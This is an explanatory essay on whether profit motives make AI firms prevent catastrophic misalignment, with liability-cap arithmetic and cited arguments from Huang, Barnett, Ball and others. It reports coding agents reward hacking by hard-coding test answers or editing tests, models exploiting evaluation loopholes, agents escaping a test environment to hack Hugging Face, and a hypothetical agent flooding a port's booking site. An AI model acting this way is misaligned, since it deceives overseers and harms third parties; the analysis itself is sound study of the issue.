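# Whether commercial self-interest is enough to make firms prevent catastrophic AI misalignment

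## How misaligned AI could cost a firm money

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what the people responsible for it intend. The consequences range from a wasted afternoon to, in the worst case researchers discuss, human extinction. Misalignment is catastrophic when its harm to society exceeds what any single firm could pay for. Private companies build most of the strongest AI systems and sell them to other companies, so their incentives to prevent harm matter a good deal. Some people think commercial self-interest is a strong enough incentive, while others think it would lead companies to prevent only some of the damage, and not the most important part.

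Misalignment differs from misuse, in which an AI system does what its user wants, as when a criminal gets it to write malware. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as lost jobs. It lists loss of control over AI among the malfunctions, and misalignment belongs there too.

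### An agent that passes the tests

Suppose an online shop asks an AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs software with little supervision, to write a function that calculates the price of sending a parcel. The shop supplies tests that give the correct prices for twenty parcels. The agent could work out the pricing rules, or it could write code that recognizes those twenty parcels and returns the listed prices. Both versions pass every test, but the second can give the wrong price for any other parcel, and the shop would find this out only when a customer sends one.

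Researchers call the shortcut reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coding agent had to write a function and was given a test file it was told not to change. Some of the files required two different outputs for the same input, so no honest solution could pass every test. An edit counted as a hack if it was meant to pass the tests without a correct general solution, for example by hard-coding the expected answers or disabling the tests.

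It is not always clear what counts as reward hacking. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven tests its task called for, but put them in a new file instead of the existing one the task required. The agent got credit it had not earned, but the researchers blamed a weak checker and did not call it reward hacking. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) defines hacking by what the agent does. An agent may read the test file, but editing it counts as hacking even if the agent's code is correct. A manager who looks only at the test results would see a pass in all of these cases.

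Developers rely on tests to decide whether an AI system is safe to release. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until after release.

### Developers and deployers

Two firms have a part in the shop's bad code. The developer trained the AI model and sells access to it, and the deployer, here the shop, uses the model in its own business. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are developers. A firm can be both. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. The company warns that misaligned behavior in this work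 could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models".

The distinction matters because the firm harmed first often cannot fix the model that caused the harm. The shop refunds its customers and pays a programmer to repair the function. It can watch the agent more closely, restrict it or drop it, but it cannot retrain the model. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, presents an economic model in which firms are in much the same position. The owner decides how much computing capacity to give an AI agent and knows the agent's goals, but cannot directly control how the agent uses it.

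The developer can change the model, but a customer's loss affects the developer only if the customer complains, leaves or sues. In *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, Sweeney (2026) argues that vendors sell the license and then leave the customer with the burden of training, redesigned work and risk. Her evidence is her own experience with business software rather than data on contracts, and it concerns disappointing products more than misaligned ones. Still, it is plausible that the customer would by default pay for the damage first and then have to fight to recover the money from the developer.

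### Five routes back to the firm

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first disclose what could cost its investors money. Anthropic did so in October 2026, in a 335-page filing with 93 pages of risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The list is a convenient inventory of the ways harm from AI could hurt a firm. But companies write such lists partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so an entry shows that a harm could reach investors and is little guide to how likely it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that the company also wanted to sound as normal as possible, and that it mostly treated alignment as an ordinary business problem.

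Misaligned AI costs a firm money most directly when the product does not work. A deployer whose agent pursues test scores pays for computing power and gets no useful software; in Pinter's terms, the owner forgoes business income. This loss comes quickly and does not depend on a lawsuit or bad press. Deployers do act on this cost. Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) covers a global survey in which 74% of enterprises had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after deploying it. An agent can disappoint for many reasons, so the figure is better evidence of how readily deployers withdraw a product than of how often the product was misaligned.

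The same failure also makes the developer lose customers, who switch to another supplier or stop buying. Anthropic is exposed to this because a large portion of its revenue depends on a few customers and distribution channels, including SpaceX and Microsoft. Customers can also cut back without leaving entirely. Palazzolo's *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* describes large customers who renegotiated with model developers when their annual contracts came up for renewal.

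A very large customer can move most of its work off a developer's models within months. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. The dispute arose because Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, not because the models misbehaved. Customers enforce their own wishes, and this one punished a developer for a restriction. Other buyers cannot leave so fast. Sweeney recalls that in 2011 a major database supplier stopped developing for a type of server on which many companies ran their most critical systems, and those companies had contracts but no alternative.

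Lenders and insurers can charge a firm more before anything has gone wrong, because they set prices based on what they expect. Sweeney mentions that the credit rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook on the dominant AI chipmaker when the firm temporarily lost its chief executive and had no formal succession plan, even though it had not defaulted on any debt. Lenders could similarly charge a firm more if they learned that it had lost control of its AI agents.

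Insurance could work similarly, with lower premiums for careful firms. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports initial signs that insurers consider a company's AI practices when deciding whether to cover it. But many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. The Decoder lists AIG, Great American and WR Berkley among those that asked US regulators for permission to exclude them from corporate policies. State regulators approved more than 80% of such requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. A firm without cover bears more of its own losses, which ought to make it careful, but it also loses an insurer that, with its own money at stake, might have inspected the firm's precautions.

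Customers, investors, insurers and business partners can cost a firm money by withdrawing or charging more, which economists call market discipline. Lawsuits and fines work through the state, and they can penalize a firm on behalf of people who never dealt with it. Wolf River Electric, for instance, sued Google for at least $110 million over what Google's AI had generated. Fines require a rule that the firm has broken, and Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. The risk of lawsuits also gives a company some reason to keep quiet about its concerns. Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation".

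Finally, the owners can lose their investment. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at the price it set for its shares in November 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Adding a fall in the share price to the other costs would mostly count them twice, since investors mark a company down largely because they expect lost customers, higher costs and court cases. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists the ways an AI failure would reach shareholders: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and damaged trust. The largest loss would come from the firm's ruin, and even then the owners can lose no more than the firm is worth.

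A firm can incur some of these costs however careful it is. Anthropic tells investors that a serious accident with any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses". A careless firm would then share the cost of its accident with the rest of the industry, including careful firms.

### Who suffers the harm

How much of a harm's cost falls on the firm depends heavily on who suffers it. If a shop's AI agent only wastes the shop's money, the shop bears the entire cost and has a full incentive to stop it. If the agent's code overcharges customers, some will notice, ask for refunds and buy elsewhere, but the shop keeps the extra money from those who don't notice.

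Third parties are people who do not buy from, work for, lend to or own the firm. Suppose a trucking company tells its AI agent to secure loading bays at a port, and the agent gets them by flooding the port's booking site with fake requests. Other companies' trucks wait for hours, and the trucking company pays nothing for the delay. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction and that the firm does not pay. If the trucking company is happy with its bays, the agent has direct alignment, meaning it does what its operator wants. But it lacks social alignment, which requires it to also respect the interests of everyone affected. Pinter credits this distinction to Korinek and Balwit (2022).

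Third parties can't take their business elsewhere, and studies of corporate reputation have found that markets punish firms less for harming them than for harming customers. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing covers AI's risks to shareholders but omits the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. With the charity Oxfam, he has compiled a register of 103 AI risks that also records who bore the harm. One entry concerns people in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged. The harm came from error rather than from an AI system with aims of its own, but it also fell on third parties.

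Misaligned AI could also harm everyone. Such harms are usually tail risks, meaning very unlikely outcomes that do very large damage. Suppose an AI system running a country's power grid has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a failure that does $5 trillion of damage. The average cost is $5 billion a year, but in 999 years out of 1,000 there is no damage, and the danger doesn't show up in the operator's accounts. Not everyone considers an AI catastrophe so unlikely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan, though this includes causes other than misalignment.

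The mechanisms that make a firm pay for harm also work less well when the harm is this large. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. In the extreme case, no customers would remain to take their business elsewhere, and no court would remain to hear a claim.

### The question in dispute

Few people dispute that the five routes make firms do something about misalignment. A shop will stop paying for an agent that fakes its results, and Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract business customers. The dispute is over the stronger claim that together the routes make a profit-seeking firm prevent the worst outcomes. A firm might fix its models every week and still fail to prevent them.

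Preventing misalignment also brings extra expense, delay or lost performance. Researchers call this the alignment tax, and developers expect to bear it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic warns investors that it may hold back a model for more testing, which could hurt its competitive position.

A firm that cares only about profit will keep spending on alignment as long as each extra dollar reduces its own expected losses by more than a dollar. Society would want the firm to count everyone's losses, so the firm will normally stop sooner than society would like. Self-interest could still be enough if the firm spends enough to make a catastrophe very unlikely. Lawsuits under existing law are one of the five ways misaligned AI could cost a firm money, so the disagreement is about whether firms also need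 new rules or charges.

Those who think self-interest is enough argue that a misaligned AI system is a bad product, and that firms will prevent catastrophe for the same reasons they avoid selling other bad products. Some critics reply that a firm's owners can lose only what the firm is worth, so the firm gives a catastrophe far less weight than the harm deserves. Others expect firms to fix the failures that customers can see and neglect hidden ones, which may be more dangerous.

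## The case that self-interest is enough

Customers pay for AI to do what they want, and a system that pursues something else is worth less to them. So a developer that wants to sell its models has to make them do what customers ask. People who find this reassuring usually add that AI failures start small, so firms can learn from them what to fix, and that very valuable firms will not risk their own survival, since a misaligned AI that killed everyone would kill their owners too.

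### A disobedient product

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, defended this view in several interviews in autumn 2026. In September he and the podcaster Ezra Klein discussed an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *Don't ship the product* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang said a lab should not ship a product it cannot control. He thought OpenAI had an engineering problem and that its testers needed to isolate the agents properly, while its developers needed to tell the software which ways of reaching its objective were off limits. He called this second task alignment.

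If Huang is right, a company can't save money by skipping alignment, because it would end up with worse technology. 董's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决* reports that Huang told Klein an unsafe technology is not an advanced one, and that alignment and evaluation are part of progress in AI. He has also dismissed fears of misalignment as made up and unscientific. He regards an AI model as code that engineers can debug by finding the root cause of a fault, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全承諾成挑戰 產業巨頭對風險認知現分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a report in The Atlantic.

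In an October interview, Huang compared AI agents to websites in the early days of the consumer internet, when clicking on the wrong page could infect a computer with a virus. Browser makers solved this by isolating each site from the rest of the machine, and Huang wants developers to seal agents in secure containers in the same way (Nolan (2026), *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*). The comparison is only partly convincing. A news page doesn't need to open the files on a reader's computer, so isolating it does little harm. But companies often buy agents to work on their files, send email and spend money, and every permission a company withholds makes the agent less useful.

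Huang's best evidence comes from his own industry. He said Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification, checking that a chip does what its designers intended, and 20% into design. No safety regulator had to demand this, since a chip that calculates wrongly is hard to sell. But he also said most AI labs put about 80% of their effort into capability. He expects that ratio to reverse, and thinks the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold. So by his own account, commercial pressure had not yet produced the amount of checking he considers normal.

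Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has since co-founded an AI startup, applies the argument to what AI systems will value. He expects customers and laws to shape those values much more than the personal views of the people who run AI companies, because a company that doesn't give customers what they want usually loses them to one that does. He thinks AI will become more general and capable gradually, so he sees no reason for this to change suddenly, though many people who accept it for today's chatbots think it will stop being true once someone builds a general AI. He concedes that training is so expensive that a few firms may dominate the industry, which would make it harder for competitors to unseat a firm that behaved badly.

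Customers' wishes are a good guide to direct alignment but a worse guide to the interests of third parties. The trucking company in the earlier example was happy with the agent that flooded a port's booking site, so a developer that catered to the company would have no commercial reason to change the agent.

### Small failures first

Learning from failure is possible only if the early failures are survivable. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* uses this point as part of its case for releasing models step by step. If capabilities grow continuously, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. If powerful AI instead arrived in one sudden jump, it would make sense to treat today's weaker systems with far more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did when it initially held back GPT-2.

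Barnett made a similar argument in June 2024 in comments on *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024), a guide for philanthropists. The full version of the guide warned that developers would have to align a powerful AI on the first try. Barnett replied that the first general systems will probably be too weak to overpower humanity, so developers will get many tries and learn something from each about how hard alignment is. He agreed that society may be unable to withdraw AI once it is in wide use, but said the same is true of electricity and the internet.

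Early chatbots fit this pattern well. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after releasing it in 2016, because it had made racist remarks. Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in November 2022 because it invented academic papers. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened a journalist in early 2023, the company kept the product but limited the length of conversations. *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (Belfield, 2023) describes these cases. The companies responded within days, and the harm was small by the standards of industrial accidents.

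But in all three cases, anyone who used the product could see the fault. Small failures prepare a firm for large ones only if the two resemble each other and the firm recognizes a failed attempt as a failure. Critics who expect firms to fix only visible faults doubt that these conditions will hold for a system that can hide what it is doing.

### Trust and the money at stake

Just after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Belfield argued that the model's most remarkable gains were in safety. OpenAI had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before release. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for forbidden content, and 40% more likely to produce factual answers. ChatGPT had grown to more than 100 million users, and OpenAI had never had to take it down and lose the income from it. Belfield thought ChatGPT succeeded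 largely because it was safe, and that Meta's withdrawn models had probably made the public trust Meta less.

The evidence is narrower than the conclusion, because the two percentages come from OpenAI's internal evaluations and the larger one concerns misuse rather than misalignment. Belfield, who disclosed that OpenAI had thanked him in a document about GPT-4's safety, also noted that Microsoft had laid off its AI ethics and society team while promoting its new models. Microsoft had earlier withdrawn Tay in embarrassment, but apparently it still saw the team as a cost it could cut.

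The sums involved are now much larger. Suppose a developer worth as much as Anthropic, $1.5 trillion, can spend $1 billion on alignment to cut its chance of ruin by a tenth of a percentage point. The reduction is worth $1.5 billion to its owners, so the spending pays even if they care only about the value of their shares. A firm this valuable has a reason to take even small risks to itself seriously, whether or not a regulator requires it.

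Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's alignment team, went further in 2023, arguing that alignment could become the main obstacle to selling advanced AI. He thought no company could deploy a future model across the economy without a reliable way to stop it from breaking the law. And if many serious experts thought that a model might destroy humanity, he expected the company's own board, the press and the government to stand in the way. He compared this to asking the US Food and Drug Administration to approve a drug with a similar risk.

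Aschenbrenner expected the public to react to advanced AI much as it had to covid. In February 2020 hardly anyone in America seemed to be paying attention, and a few weeks later the country locked down. He predicted that the response to AI would be clumsy but intense, and that if anything it could make firms too cautious. A lab would then need a solution to alignment so clear that most experts agreed it worked. He thought that even if labs faced this requirement in only half of the futures he could imagine, alignment would be enormously valuable commercially.

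Aschenbrenner thought that labs had a huge commercial incentive to solve alignment and ought to respond to it, but that they were failing to. In 2023 he judged that they were not on track to align superhuman AI and that their plans relied on improvising when the time came. He also thought the methods then in use would stop working, because people can't reliably judge 100,000 lines of code that are too complicated for them to understand.

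His argument also depends on people outside the market. Customers might be satisfied by a model that merely seems safe, so the government and the public have to be harder to fool. Several other optimists rely on the law. Belfield expected regulation in Europe and America to require safety testing soon, and Huang told Klein that companies shipping unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability. Huang also endorsed outside safety auditors.

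The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect businesses to find that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. But in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they want regulation to push firms whose incentives are too weak. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that an AI could escape its owners' control unnoticed, because they would be testing and monitoring it. Even so, he proposed in 2023 that developers pay extra damages for accidents that come close to the conditions for a catastrophe. Most supposed defenders of the claim that firms need no new rules therefore hold a more moderate view.

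### Safety work that pays for itself

Some safety work makes a product more valuable instead of adding to the alignment tax, and some people in the field call this an alignment windfall. One definition of a windfall is an investment that a company expects to raise its profits within 3 to 12 months and also to help align very powerful AI in the future. A company would make such an investment even if nobody there cared about catastrophe.

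The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, and the developer then trains the model to give more answers like those. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, estimated that this made up 5–20% of the total cost of an early model trained to follow instructions. The cost is easily worth paying. Nathan Labenz, who tested an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, found it amoral. At one point it suggested targeted assassination as the best way to slow down AI progress. OpenAI could hardly have sold that version to the public.

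Tools that let engineers look inside a model can help them find ordinary bugs as well as hidden goals. A firm can sell research software that breaks a hard question into small steps a person can check, and customers will pay for this because their reputations depend on the answers. Companies with a good safety record may also find it easier to hire, since most people would rather work somewhere they approve of.

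Some safety work is also profitable, and these windfalls are a good reason to expect firms to do a lot of it. But firms will leave out safety work that brings no commercial benefit. For example, testing whether a model would behave differently once it was powerful enough to resist correction has no effect on next year's sales if the current model is too weak to try. Firms may also miss profitable safety work that takes longer to discover, especially startups, which tend to plan only a month or two ahead. Outsiders could help by finding such work and publishing it.

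A firm that discovers a profitable way to align its models has a commercial reason to keep it from its rivals, as Aschenbrenner noticed. The more profitable the technique is, the stronger that reason becomes. The firm's own models would be safer, but its rivals could go on releasing models without the technique, and a catastrophe caused by any of those models would harm everyone.

### The owners would die too

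The arguments so far concern money, and a firm's owners can lose only what the firm is worth. Barnett avoids this limit in his comments on the guide for philanthropists. The guide described the dangers of AI as negative externalities, like those of a chemical company that pollutes a river. Barnett replied that developers share the risk of extinction with everyone else. He argued that it is unclear that fully rational and well-informed developers would have any incentive to race dangerously.

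Barnett concluded that the main danger is ignorance. Nobody can easily predict the effects of decades of widespread AI use, so developers may act unwisely without realizing it. He thought it important to distinguish this from an externality because the remedies differ. If developers impose costs on others, a government can tax or regulate AI development. If they simply don't know what will happen, studying how AI is likely to develop and affect the world would help more.

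AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains why knowing about a risk might not be enough to stop people from taking it. A small extinction risk can matter much less to a person than the benefits of taking it, even if that person cares unusually strongly about humanity's future. If rival firms will take similar risks anyway, one person who holds back gives up the benefits and removes only part of the danger.

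In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much risk from AI people should accept if they share it. He considers an AI that makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. Society can switch it off at any time and keep the gains. Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. People should run the AI as long as this ratio, multiplied by the annual risk, is less than the growth rate. At the start, 6 × 1% = 6%, which is less than 10%, so they should turn it on.

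As people grow richer, their lives become worth more relative to further consumption, so at some point they should stop running the AI. How soon depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, they should run the AI for 40 years, during which consumption rises about 55-fold and the chance of extinction is about one in three. If each doubling adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

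In this example, everyone gains the same amount and faces the same risk, so an owner of the AI would make the same choice as society. Barnett is right that there is no externality here. But that choice may still be unsafe, because even fully informed people might accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

Real owners gain more than other people. Jones does not treat them separately, but his formula can show how much this matters. Suppose the owner's consumption grows by 20% a year and the risk of extinction stays at 1% a year. If every doubling of consumption adds the same wellbeing, the owner would run the AI for 70 years rather than 40, and the total chance of extinction rises from a third to a half. If each doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the last, the owner would stop after five and a half years rather than four and a half, and the chance rises only from about 4% to 5%. An owner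 who already has more money than they can enjoy would therefore be nearly as cautious as society, so the shared-fate argument is more convincing for a billionaire founder than for an engineer hoping to become rich.

The argument is much weaker when reducing the risk costs money. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. Economists commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million. The measure is then worth $34 billion to the 340 million people in the United States alone, but only $100 to a single owner. Even if the owner valued their own life at a thousand times the usual figure, the measure would be worth only $100,000 to them. A company that counted the lives of a million shareholders would still put the benefit at only $100 million, a tenth of the cost. Nearly all the benefit goes to people who are not paying, which is an externality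 even though the owners would die with everyone else.

Jones's 2025 paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* estimates how much is at stake for society. At the usual value of a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's economic output per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, this would justify spending at least 5% of national output a year, provided the money removes the risk. Jones also built a fuller model that allows for doubt about whether it would. Under most of the assumptions he tried, the best level of spending was still at least 1% of output a year, or about $300 billion for the United States. These figures place no value on future generations. Jones compares them with the covid pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of output to avoid a mortality risk of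 roughly 0.3%.

Ignorance is a serious problem too, because an owner's fear of death can only restrain a firm if the owner believes in the danger. Huang puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% (Hong 2026, *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*), whereas Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put it at 10–25%. But ignorance is partly a result of the same externality. A firm that researches whether its models are dangerous bears the whole cost and may learn that it has to delay a product, while everyone shares the benefit of knowing. A firm guided only by profit would therefore learn less about the danger than society would want.

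Barnett's side of the argument can be tested. If labs privately wanted everyone to slow down and raced only because their rivals did, we would expect them to ask governments to slow the whole industry. For years there was little sign of this. But Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Amodei was publicly calling for slower development. More than 1,300 lab employees had also signed a letter describing intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down on its own.

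Huang rejected the letter's premise and told Klein that nobody was pushing labs to ship untested products. He told Fortune that AI leaders who believe the technology could end civilization "really ought to stop working on it". Amodei and his colleagues have not stopped, perhaps because they think the benefits are worth the risk, or because they expect to handle it better than the rivals who would take their place. In either case, knowing about the danger to their own lives has not been enough to make them hold back on their own.

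## The case that firms bear only a capped share of the harm

Critics of the self-interest argument usually accept that a disaster would ruin the company behind it, but they object that the company would lose much less than the damage it caused. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan, gave an example in spring 2026. Suppose a criminal uses a model from Anthropic, which was then worth about $800 billion, for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. If the victims sued and took everything the company had, they would still be $4.2 trillion short. Ball concluded that a company has "little incentive" to avoid such a disaster if avoiding it costs real money today.

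Ball is wary of regulation. He argued against a ban on superintelligence in a debate with the MIT professor Max Tegmark, which Liron Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He worried that established industries would use a licensing system to block useful technology. But when Tegmark asked whom a company would pay if everyone were dead, Ball agreed that lawsuits could not help. He also called tail risks a classic case for public policy that goes beyond suing companies afterwards. In June 2026 he announced on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he was going to build a policy team at OpenAI.

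His example involves misuse rather than misalignment, but the arithmetic would be the same if an AI agent did the damage while pursuing its own aims, because it depends on the size of the harm relative to the value of the firm.

The blogger Ryan Baker quotes Ball's example in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (2026) but thinks "little incentive" is too strong. A company that could lose hundreds of billions of dollars has a large incentive to be careful, though a smaller one than society needs.

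### What a profit-seeking firm would spend

Suppose a firm spends *s* billion dollars a year on safety, and every extra billion cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. The chance of a disaster in any year is then

p(s) = p0 · exp(−ks)

where p0 is the chance if the firm spends nothing and k measures how well the money works. With k = 0.5, the first billion cuts the risk by 39%, and the next billion cuts what is left by another 39%. Each billion therefore prevents less than the one before.

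Let L be the owners' loss if the disaster happens. It is the firm's share of the harm, and it can never be more than the firm's value, V. The firm wants to make its total expected cost, s + p(s)·L, as small as possible. An extra dollar of safety saves the owners k·p(s)·L dollars on average, so they stop when this falls to one dollar. At that point the firm is spending

s = ln(k·p0·L) / k

where ln is the natural logarithm. If k·p0·L is below 1, even the first dollar saves the owners less than a dollar, and the firm spends nothing.

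A firm that spends on safety leaves a yearly risk of 1/(kL). Replacing L with the whole harm, H, gives the level of risk that is best for society, 1/(kH). The firm therefore leaves H/L times as much risk as is best for society. If the harm is ten times what the owners can lose, the risk is ten times too high, whatever the values of p0 and k, provided that both the firm and society would spend something.

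In Ball's example, V is $800 billion and H is $5 trillion. If the risk is 1% a year without safety spending and k is 0.5 per billion dollars, then k·p0·L for the firm is 0.5 × 0.01 × 800 = 4, so it would spend about $2.8 billion a year and leave an annual risk of 0.25%. For society, k·p0·L is 0.5 × 0.01 × 5,000 = 25, so it would spend about $6.4 billion a year and leave an annual risk of 0.04%. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 5% with the firm's spending and under 1% with society's.

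This firm removes three quarters of the risk even though the only legal pressure on it is the threat of ruin. Spending an extra $3.7 billion a year would prevent another $10.5 billion of expected damage, but only $1.7 billion of that saving would go to the firm's owners, so they would lose money.

In this example the firm spends nothing to prevent a disaster with a yearly chance below 0.25%, because the first dollar spent would not pay for itself. If the $5 trillion disaster has a yearly chance of 0.2%, the firm ignores it, even though the expected damage is $10 billion a year and society would spend $3.2 billion to reduce it.

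The size of the firm makes a big difference, as the following figures for the same disaster show.

| Value of the firm | Yearly safety spending | Yearly risk left |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | nothing | 1% |
| $400 billion | $1.4 billion | 0.5% |
| $800 billion | $2.8 billion | 0.25% |
| $1.5 trillion | $4.0 billion | 0.13% |
| $5 trillion | $6.4 billion | 0.04% |

The optimists are right that a more valuable firm has more reason to be careful, and a firm worth as much as the harm would be exactly as careful as society wants. By this reasoning, Anthropic had a stronger incentive to be careful at its November 2026 price of $1.5 trillion than when Ball wrote. But a firm worth less than $200 billion would spend nothing to prevent this disaster, which is worrying if small companies can build or copy systems nearly as dangerous as the leaders'.

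Baker thinks the real cap is lower than a company's market value, because much of that value is goodwill. A company that had to pay out half its market value would already be bankrupt, so he caps the loss at $400 billion. He also uses a much smaller risk, 1 in 10,000, and finds that the firm would spend $13.3 million while society would want it to spend $35.2 million. These sums are hundreds of times smaller than those above, mainly because his figures imply that cutting the risk tenfold takes $20 million, compared with $4.6 billion in the example above. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so the dollar amounts are only illustrations. The ratio of the risk the firm leaves to the risk society would accept is more reliable. With a $5 trillion harm and a $400 billion cap, that ratio is 12.5.

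He also points out that money a regulator forces a company to spend may do less good than money it chooses to spend. Suppose the firm in Ball's example spends its $2.8 billion well, but every further dollar is only half as effective. Society would then want the firm to spend another $4.6 billion and would have to accept a risk of 0.08%. That is twice the risk it would accept if the extra dollars were fully effective, but a third of the risk the firm would leave on its own.

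Once the harm exceeds the cap, a larger disaster does not increase the firm's loss. At Jones's figure of $10 million per life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, more than 4,000 times the value of the firm in Ball's example. The firm would still spend $2.8 billion, unless its owners also feared for their own lives.

Counting future people would make H larger still. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, discusses them in the Treasury's lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). People not yet born cannot vote, buy insurance or sue, so no market can reflect how much they would pay for humanity to survive. Whether to count them is disputed. On some views, preventing someone from ever existing harms nobody, and extinction is terrible only because of what it does to people alive at the time. But the firm spends the same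 whether or not future people count, since a higher H does not raise L.

### Why the people at risk don't pay for more

The public could in principle pay the owners for more safety. In Ball's example, the extra $3.7 billion of spending would cost the owners $2 billion after their own savings and save everyone else about $8.8 billion, so any payment between those two figures would leave both sides better off. Economists call this Coasean bargaining, after Ronald Coase, who argued that people can settle an externality among themselves if property rights are clear and bargaining costs are low.

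*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who normally favors free markets, argues that bargaining between firms and the people they harm is unlikely to work for AI. If a bakery is noisy, the neighbors can negotiate with the baker, perhaps for free bread. If its smoke covers a city, there are too many victims to bargain with, but the city government can step in. Pollution that crosses borders requires agreement between governments, and if the damage also comes decades later, politicians have little reason to act quickly. AI risk has all these problems, and people also disagree about whether the risk exists.

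One reader of the essay thought property rights were the hardest obstacle. Any bargain needs someone to enforce it, and an AI that took over could destroy the government meant to do that. Even without a takeover, each person at risk would gain from a deal whether or not they had paid for it, so most would leave others to pay.

### Spread-out, delayed and untraceable harms

The cap matters only when the harm exceeds what the firm is worth. Firms also avoid paying in full for many harms they could afford. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that an AI billing agent overcharges 100 million households by an average of $500 each. The harm would be $50 billion, which a firm worth $800 billion could afford. But most households would not notice, and few would go to court over $500, so the firm might pay only a tenth of the total, or $5 billion.

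With k at 0.5 as before, the first dollar of prevention saves society $2.50 but saves the firm only 25 cents, so the firm spends nothing. The best level of spending for society is $1.8 billion a year, which would cut the risk from 10% to 4%. Prevention would be worthwhile for the firm only if it had to pay for more than 40% of the harm. If victims complained somewhat more often, raising the firm's share from, say, a tenth to a fifth, it would still spend nothing.

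Firms would probably pay nothing for some of the harms they cause. In *The limits of liability*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) strongly supports using lawsuits to make AI safer, but he doubts that courts could do much about AI systems that spread misinformation or interfere with elections. He also considers harm that comes through a long chain of events. For example, a leading developer might publish details of its training methods, which could help slower rivals catch up and push the leaders to hurry and take less care. Weil thinks it would be neither fair nor feasible to hold the first developer responsible for the resulting harm.

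Even with a shorter chain, victims may not be able to prove what happened. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) complain that many AI labs reveal too little about their safety measures, tests and internal governance for anyone to check their claims or establish liability after an accident. This affects large harms too. If victims of a $5 trillion disaster could trace it to the right firm only half the time, the firm's expected loss from a disaster would fall from $800 billion to $400 billion, and the firm would leave twice as much risk in place.

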